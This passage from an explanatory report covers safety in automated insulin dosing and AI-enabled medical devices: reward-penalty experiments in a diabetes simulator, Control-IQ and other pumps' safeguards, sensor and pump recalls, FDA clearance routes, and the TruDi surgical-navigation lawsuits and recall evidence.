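where the sum covers every situation. Suppose there are only two, and the trusted policy leaves glucose dangerously high 1% of the time. If the new policy raises this to 2%, √χ² is about 0.1. If it raises it to 40%, √χ² is about 3.9. The penalty therefore allows small changes but strongly discourages long periods in conditions that the trusted policy avoids.

The table gives the median health score from five training runs, in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better.

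| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the insulin-cost proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty for choosing different doses | −74.8 |
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with a penalty for producing different combinations of glucose and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

The last penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and the policy trained directly on health. Penalising doses that differed from the trusted policy's did not help, because small differences add up. In one of the team's examples, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each of the day's 288 steps left typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

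The result depends heavily on λ. A penalty 20 times weaker than the best one gave a score of −164, and one five times stronger gave −113, both worse than using the trusted policy. The researchers reported the best setting for each method, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer without the true reward could not choose λ this way. Their theory gives a formula for λ, but using it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which the designer would have to estimate.

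The mathematical guarantee also covers only average reward, so a policy could improve the average and still cause a rare, severe overdose. If the trusted policy handles a faulty sensor badly, staying close to it offers no protection. Here, the simplest correction was to put health in the reward, which gave the best score of all. The penalty for departing from the trusted policy is more useful when nobody can write down the true goal.

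### How Control-IQ chooses a dose

Commercial pumps limit their algorithms with explicit rules. One widely used algorithm is Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, which FDA (2019) authorised in December of that year. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, sets out most of its rules in a comparison of five systems:

- Every five minutes, Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the basal rate to keep it between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL.
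- If it predicts more than 180, it can give a correction bolus, but no more than one an hour.
- If it has no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it returns to the basal rates programmed into the pump and gives no automatic corrections. Automation resumes when the readings do.

The pump also stops basal insulin when it predicts low glucose. In exercise mode, it does so when the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*. CUH's *Tandem T:Slim X2*, a guide for patients at a Cambridge hospital, says an automatic correction is 60% of the calculated dose and accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses. If the calculation gives 3 units, the pump delivers 1.8 and waits at least an hour before correcting again. The smaller dose and the wait treat a real high more slowly but do less harm if the reading was wrong.

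The algorithm also has limits on who should use it. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) warns against using version 7.8 for anyone who is under six, weighs less than 25 kilograms or needs less than 10 units of insulin a day. An error of half a unit is a much larger share of a small child's daily dose than of an adult's. The newer Control-IQ+ is for people aged two and older with type 1 diabetes and adults with type 2. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records a further clearance in April 2026.

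The designers of other systems chose different responses to missing sensor data:

| System | Response when readings stop |
|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives a basal rate set by its algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose |
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a similar basal rate, then returns to programmed rates if the user does not enter a finger-stick reading in time |
| twiist | After 15 minutes without data, returns to programmed rates within half an hour |
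| iLet | Asks for finger-stick readings and continues for up to 72 hours, then stops insulin until the sensor reconnects |

Returning to a programmed rate is a reasonable fallback because people use such rates with ordinary pumps. But it can restart insulin while glucose is low if the signal is lost just after the algorithm suspends delivery. The iLet has no programmed rates, so its users need another way to take insulin if the sensor stops working for more than three days.

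### Simulation and the human trial

Developers can test these rules on virtual patients before they involve real ones. Both sets of reward experiments used the UVA/Padova simulator, which comes from the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its equations describe how meals and insulin change glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The FDA has accepted it in place of animal trials for testing insulin-dosing algorithms, but it does not replace human trials. Developers can use it to repeat the same meal with different doses, or to see how an algorithm behaves after a large overdose, without hurting anyone.

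The simulator includes noise in the sensor readings, but it cannot reveal a manufacturing defect that nobody has put into the model.

Control-IQ's main trial assigned 168 people aged 14 and over at random to the automated system or to a pump and sensor without it. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that all of them completed the six months. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* gives more of the results:

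| | Control-IQ, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61% → 71% | 59% → 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.6% → 1.6% | 2.9% → 2.3% |

Control-IQ users gained about 2.4 hours a day in the target glucose range. Glucose sensors measured this gain, so a biased sensor could distort it. HbA1c, a laboratory blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, provides a separate check. It fell by 0.3 percentage points with Control-IQ and did not improve in the comparison group.

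A later analysis of seven randomised trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found a similar benefit of about 12 percentage points in time in range, but no statistically significant reduction in low glucose during the day. The evidence that Control-IQ reduces high glucose is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents daytime lows.

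These trials are strong evidence that the average user benefits, but they were too small to rule out rare equipment failures. Even if all 168 people in the first trial had used Control-IQ and none had suffered a particular serious injury, the rule of three would show only that the injury's rate was probably below one per 28 years of use. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) covers 9,451 users, who typically kept automation on 94% of the time. But it included only people with more than a year of data, so it left out anyone who gave up earlier because the system worked badly for them.

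### What a cap does to a wrong command

Omnipod 5's algorithm can raise the basal rate to no more than four times the user's usual automated rate. Suppose the usual rate is 0.8 units an hour, one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the user's true glucose is a healthy 120 mg/dL. A false high reading or a software fault then makes the algorithm call for 5 units in a single five-minute step.

Without a cap, that dose could lower glucose by 250, which is more than twice the user's current level. The cap allows 3.2 units an hour, or 0.27 units in five minutes. The user needed 0.07 units of this anyway, which leaves an almost harmless excess of 0.2 units, enough to lower glucose by 10.

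The cap limits the rate of the overdose but not its total size, so if the fault continues, the pump delivers another 0.2 unnecessary units every five minutes. After 25 minutes the excess is 1 unit, enough to bring glucose down to 70 mg/dL. After an hour it is 2.4 units, which could in principle lower glucose by the full 120 mg/dL, though the user might eat in time and the body has some defences against low glucose.

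A second cap, on insulin on board, could stop delivery once the excess reached 1 unit. But a person who has just eaten a large meal may need several active units, so a cap low enough to prevent every overdose would leave many meals undertreated. Omnipod 5 also asks the user to check the sensor after a long period at maximum delivery. This check can catch an error that the delivery cap only slows, if the user is awake and responds.

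### Abbott's false low readings

A cap does not protect users when the algorithm gives too little insulin. In November 2025, the American manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give false low readings, which might lead users to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin (Abbott, 2025). About 3 million sensors in the United States were potentially affected, and Abbott estimated that half had already expired or been used.

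Many people dose insulin manually and use these sensors only as a guide. But ADCES lists the Libre 3 Plus as compatible with the t:slim X2, Omnipod 5, twiist and iLet pumps, so a false reading can also go directly to a dosing algorithm.

If a sensor always reads 80 mg/dL too low and the algorithm aims for 120, the pump will tend to hold the reading at 120 and the user's true glucose at 200. The error is hard to notice because the screen shows excellent control. If the sensor is instead stuck at 60, the algorithm keeps basal insulin suspended while true glucose rises. At the 0.8-unit hourly rate in the earlier example, six hours of suspension would withhold 4.8 units. The fallback for missing data is not triggered, because readings are still arriving.

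Some systems limit how long this can last. After a prolonged suspension, Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm to check blood glucose and returns to a basal rate that does not depend on the sensor. This protects someone whose low reading is false but gives insulin to someone whose glucose really is low, so the alarm matters as much as the dose. Tandem Diabetes Care advertises the opposite behaviour in *Control-IQ+ Technology*, saying that persistent highs or lows do not take users out of automation. This is convenient when the sensor is accurate but could prolong the harm if its readings are stuck too low.

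The best check on a sensor reading is a finger-stick test, since it uses a separate device and measures blood directly. An endocrinologist told WTOP that users should take one whenever the sensor reads low, and should consider whether the reading matches how they feel. A small difference between the sensor and the finger-stick test may only reflect the sensor's normal delay. Like the original MCAS, a pump with one glucose sensor has nothing else to compare the reading with, so it depends on the user, who may be asleep, to notice a fault.

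### Injuries, deaths and cause

Abbott first reported 736 severe events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860, according to KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate readings* (2026), while deaths remained at seven. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification.

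The sensor fault is better established than its role in each injury. Abbott found the false readings through internal testing, traced them to one of several production lines and said it had corrected the cause. It described the injuries and deaths only as "potentially associated" with the fault. The published totals do not separate people who used automated pumps from those who chose their own doses, so they cannot show how many injuries an algorithm contributed to.

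Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, which retells an NBC News report, describes a lawsuit over a man with type 2 diabetes who died eight days before Abbott's warning. His son blames the sensor, but the lawsuit does not establish the cause of death. The article also describes a 71-year-old woman who went to an emergency department several times because her sensor showed low glucose. A finger-stick test at the hospital gave a normal result.

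### An alarm that stopped insulin

A year later, a safeguard caused the same kind of harm. Insulin pumps monitor for blockages because a blocked tube can leave the user without insulin. Some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October 2026.

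A false blockage alarm that stops insulin is more dangerous than an unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS. The pilot can resume the flight after a pull-up, but the pump has no equally safe state to return to. Stopping insulin protects someone whose glucose is falling but endangers someone whose glucose is rising, and a blockage detector does not measure glucose. If the detector's signal is ambiguous, the pump could sound the alarm and keep trying to deliver the basal dose. That would avoid some needless interruptions, but if the blockage were real, insulin might build up behind it and enter the body all at once when it cleared.

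Tandem told customers to stop using the pumps it had identified and sent new instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps. The instructions may help people respond faster, but someone still has to hear the alarm and restart the insulin.

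## AI-enabled medical devices on the market: TruDi and the recall record

Control-IQ was tested in a six-month randomised trial in people with diabetes, but most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States go on sale without a comparable trial. Their makers instead show the FDA that the new device is similar enough to an older one. This brings software into hospitals quickly, but many of the remaining flaws are then discovered through injury reports and recalls, which rarely show whether the AI was at fault.

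### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorisations of such devices up to June 2026. They came by three routes:

| Route | What the maker must show | Authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called its predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
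| De Novo classification | A new kind of device, of low to moderate risk, is safe and effective enough without a predicate | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

The FDA authorised 18 AI-enabled devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the entries on its list of these devices are for radiology. Updated versions of a product can have separate entries, so the list covers roughly 1,200 different devices.

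The predicate need not use AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* traced the 141 main predicates behind the 510(k) clearances of 2024 and found no machine learning in 50 of them. Comparing a device that uses machine learning with a device that has none gives little evidence of how the trained model will perform on patients unlike those in its training data.

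Small losses can also build up along a chain of predicates. Suppose a program finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept as equivalent a successor that finds 88%. If each of the next four devices loses two more percentage points, the last one finds only 80%, although no device was much worse than the one before it.

Makers usually test their devices, but mostly on stored data. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 radiology devices. Only 5% had prospective testing, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases. In 8%, the tests included a person working with the device. The second figure is a concern because a test of the program alone can't show whether a radiologist will trust it too much or ignore it. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported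 clinical testing for 22.8% of orthopaedic devices.

### Approving updates in advance

A trained model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. Its maker may want to retrain it often, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review some future changes along with the original device. It has three parts:

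1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that an update must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each update still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and does no worse on any type of scanner. If an update passed, the maker could release it without asking the regulator again. Teaching the program to look for tumours would need a new submission because it would be a new use.

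*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's current advice for all three routes to market. The agency first issued it in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. It also explains what makers must tell users and which changes still need a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA published a draft of broader guidance, on managing AI devices throughout their life, in January 2025, and Alshahrani still described it as a draft in November 2026.

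How well a plan protects patients depends on its tests. If a maker tries 20 updates that are no better than the current model, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Using fresh test data for each update would reduce this problem. The maker should also compare each update with both the original model and the latest one, since a series of small losses could otherwise go unnoticed. It should keep the previous version so that it can reinstall it if an update fails, as Airbus could with the A320.

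In Europe, most AI programs that support diagnosis fall into class IIa or IIb, the two middle risk classes of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess them, whereas in the United States a government agency does this. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a high-risk category with duties on data quality, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after release, as *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (2026) summarises. These duties take effect in stages. The European rules therefore cover training data more explicitly than American clearance does, but neither system generally requires a randomised trial of a diagnostic program.

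### TruDi before and after machine learning

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, so a small error in the displayed position can be serious. The surgeon moves the instruments, but may have little else to check the display against when bone blocks the view.

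Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that TruDi would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon selects. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after the change:

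| | Before (about three years) | After (late 2021 to November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the later injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

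Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on them in June 2022 and May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing what it measured, because mislabelling one artery in five would be very dangerous, whereas failing to suggest a path in one case out of five would be a nuisance.

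Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury.

As of February 2026, the courts had not settled the question, and Reuters reported that both suits were continuing. The Texas Court of Appeals had ruled for Acclarent in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), but only on a procedural matter. Ralph had asked to question the company under oath before suing, and the court held that she had not shown why this was necessary, according to HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case*.

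The FDA has recorded one definite software fault in TruDi. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using TruDi with a particular curette (a scraping instrument) because the display showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists fluid leaks, damage to the skull base and impaired vision among the possible harms. The recall covered 141 units, and a new software version corrected the fault.

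This recall proves that a software change made TruDi's display inaccurate, but there is no mention of AI in the record. The recall also does not explain the strokes. It covered only the curette, and the surgeon in Ralph's operation was using a balloon.

### Why the report counts cannot settle the cause

The FDA received roughly nine times as many TruDi reports per year after the change as before it. Some of that increase may be unrelated to machine learning. Surgeons may have used TruDi more often, hospitals may have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

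How surprising the rise in injuries is depends heavily on how many operations used TruDi. Suppose surgeons used it equally often every year and every injury was reported. If 11 injuries were spread at random over seven years, the chance that at least 10 would fall in the last four is about 2%. If yearly use had doubled in the later period, the chance would be about 15%. The reports are therefore a good reason to investigate, but growing sales could explain much of the rise.

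Even a proven rise in the injury rate would not show which part of the device was at fault. Reuters describes machine learning that recognises anatomy and plans a path, but most of the injury reports alleged errors in an instrument's position. Such errors could come from the tracking sensors, poor alignment between the patient's head and the scan, conventional code or the learned model.

Engineers could test part of this without patients by placing an instrument at known points in a model skull and comparing its true and displayed positions with the machine-learning functions on and off. To investigate the injuries, they would need the software version and recorded positions from each operation, and scans of the damage. To compare injury rates, they would also need the number of operations with each version, ideally from hospitals that received the update on different, randomly chosen dates.

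*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in the FDA's public adverse event database on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The reports contain nothing about the data used to develop a model, so an analyst cannot check whether an injured patient belonged to a group missing from the training data.

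Reuters found 1,401 reports on devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share could overstate AI errors, because some reported errors may have other causes. Sixteen reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but the company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one such event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed. The share could also understate AI errors, because doctors will not report a tumour that a program missed if they never learn of the error.

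### What the recalls were for

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than injury reports, because the maker has usually confirmed a problem. A recall can mean correcting a device, such as with new software, or removing it from use.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them. The study counted every pairing of a device with a recall number, so one fault that affected several devices could count several times.

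Of the 182 recalls of AI devices, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This is a measure of how early the recalls came, and it doesn't show that AI devices were twice as likely to be recalled. The comparison is also biased toward early recalls because many AI devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can't have been recalled in its third year.

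Their survival analysis handles this better because it accounts for how long each device had been on sale. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, and 6.5% within three. The risk in the first year was about twice the yearly risk over the next two. Recalls did cluster early, which suggests that better testing could have found some of the faults.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices:

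| Devices | Share with a recall |
|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 2.6% |
| Without one | 7.8% |
| Standalone software | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 12.1% |

The link between missing studies and recalls became uncertain once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices. Devices whose public documents did not show whether a study existed had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The link between hardware and recalls was much clearer, at 4.45 times the risk, with a range from 1.92 to 10.66. A scanner has motors, cables and power supplies that can fail, so some recalls of "AI devices" have little to do with AI. The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so they don't independently confirm each other.

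Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by the cause in the FDA's records:

| Recorded cause | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Software design or software changes | 75 (46%) |
| Still under investigation by the maker | 37 (23%) |
| Manufacturing process or its design | 22 (14%) |
| Device design | 13 (8%) |
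| Everything else | 15 (9%) |

Software accounted for only 9% of recalls among 510(k) devices in general. But the FDA has no separate category for learned models, so the 46% can include ordinary programming errors. These can be just as harmful, as the Therac-25 showed, but they need different fixes. A programmer can repair a start-up fault in the code, while a model that misses tumours in young women may need new training data. Based on the public record, learned models could account for at most roughly 46% of recalls, plus whatever the unfinished investigations add, but the record gives no useful lower limit.

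### How few devices have trials

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. They call these trials prospective, although they list four as retrospective in their table.

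In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Three measured the process of care, such as staff efficiency. Only three measured what happened to patients, such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants.

An accurate result helps a patient only if somebody acts on it and the treatment works. A program might find more small tumours without extending anyone's life if most of those tumours would never have caused symptoms. A program can also do much worse in use than its makers expected. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis alert, used in more than half of US hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

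The true number of trials is probably higher than 34. The researchers relied largely on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which often reach the market by the same route. Their results show that public evidence of benefit is scarce, but they do not show that AI devices have less of it than other devices.

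### Monitoring after release or trials first

Supporters of faster clearance can point out that software changes quickly. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, accept that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Waiting also delays patients' access to a device if it works. Most AI devices have not been recalled, and Lee and colleagues estimated that 92% go their first five years without a recall.

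Trials can miss rare injuries too. Suppose a navigation error causes a stroke in one operation out of 5,000. A trial with 1,000 operations using the device would have only an 18% chance of including even one such stroke, so somebody has to keep monitoring for injuries after release.

But this argument depends on effective monitoring, and the FDA often cannot tell from its current system whether a problem came from an AI error or a loose cable. The agency has also lost people who could investigate. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for assessing these devices had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. A government spokesman said that the agency was holding AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and was still recruiting.

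Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering evidence in stages. Makers would test a device on varied records before clearance, study it in at least 500 patients in ordinary care around the time of clearance, and then run a trial with at least 2,000 patients to measure health outcomes. But the number of patients needed depends on the size of the benefit, so a fixed minimum would be too small for many devices and needlessly large for others.

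Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker produces confirming evidence. One of them, Tinglong Dai, said in a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should either require human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". An expiry date gives the maker a reason to collect the data missing in the TruDi case, such as the number of operations with each version. It could also take a useful device off the market if its maker is too small to pay for a trial.

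The amount of evidence required before release should depend on how much harm an error could do before someone corrects it. A program that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue could reasonably go on sale after tests on stored scans, under a clearance that expires, if the radiologist still reads every scan without long delays. A system that guides an instrument near the carotid artery needs more evidence, starting with tests in a model skull of how accurately it displays the instrument's position, followed by a supervised study in patients. These tests would take far less time than a trial large enough to measure stroke risk, and the maker could repeat the model-skull test after every software update.
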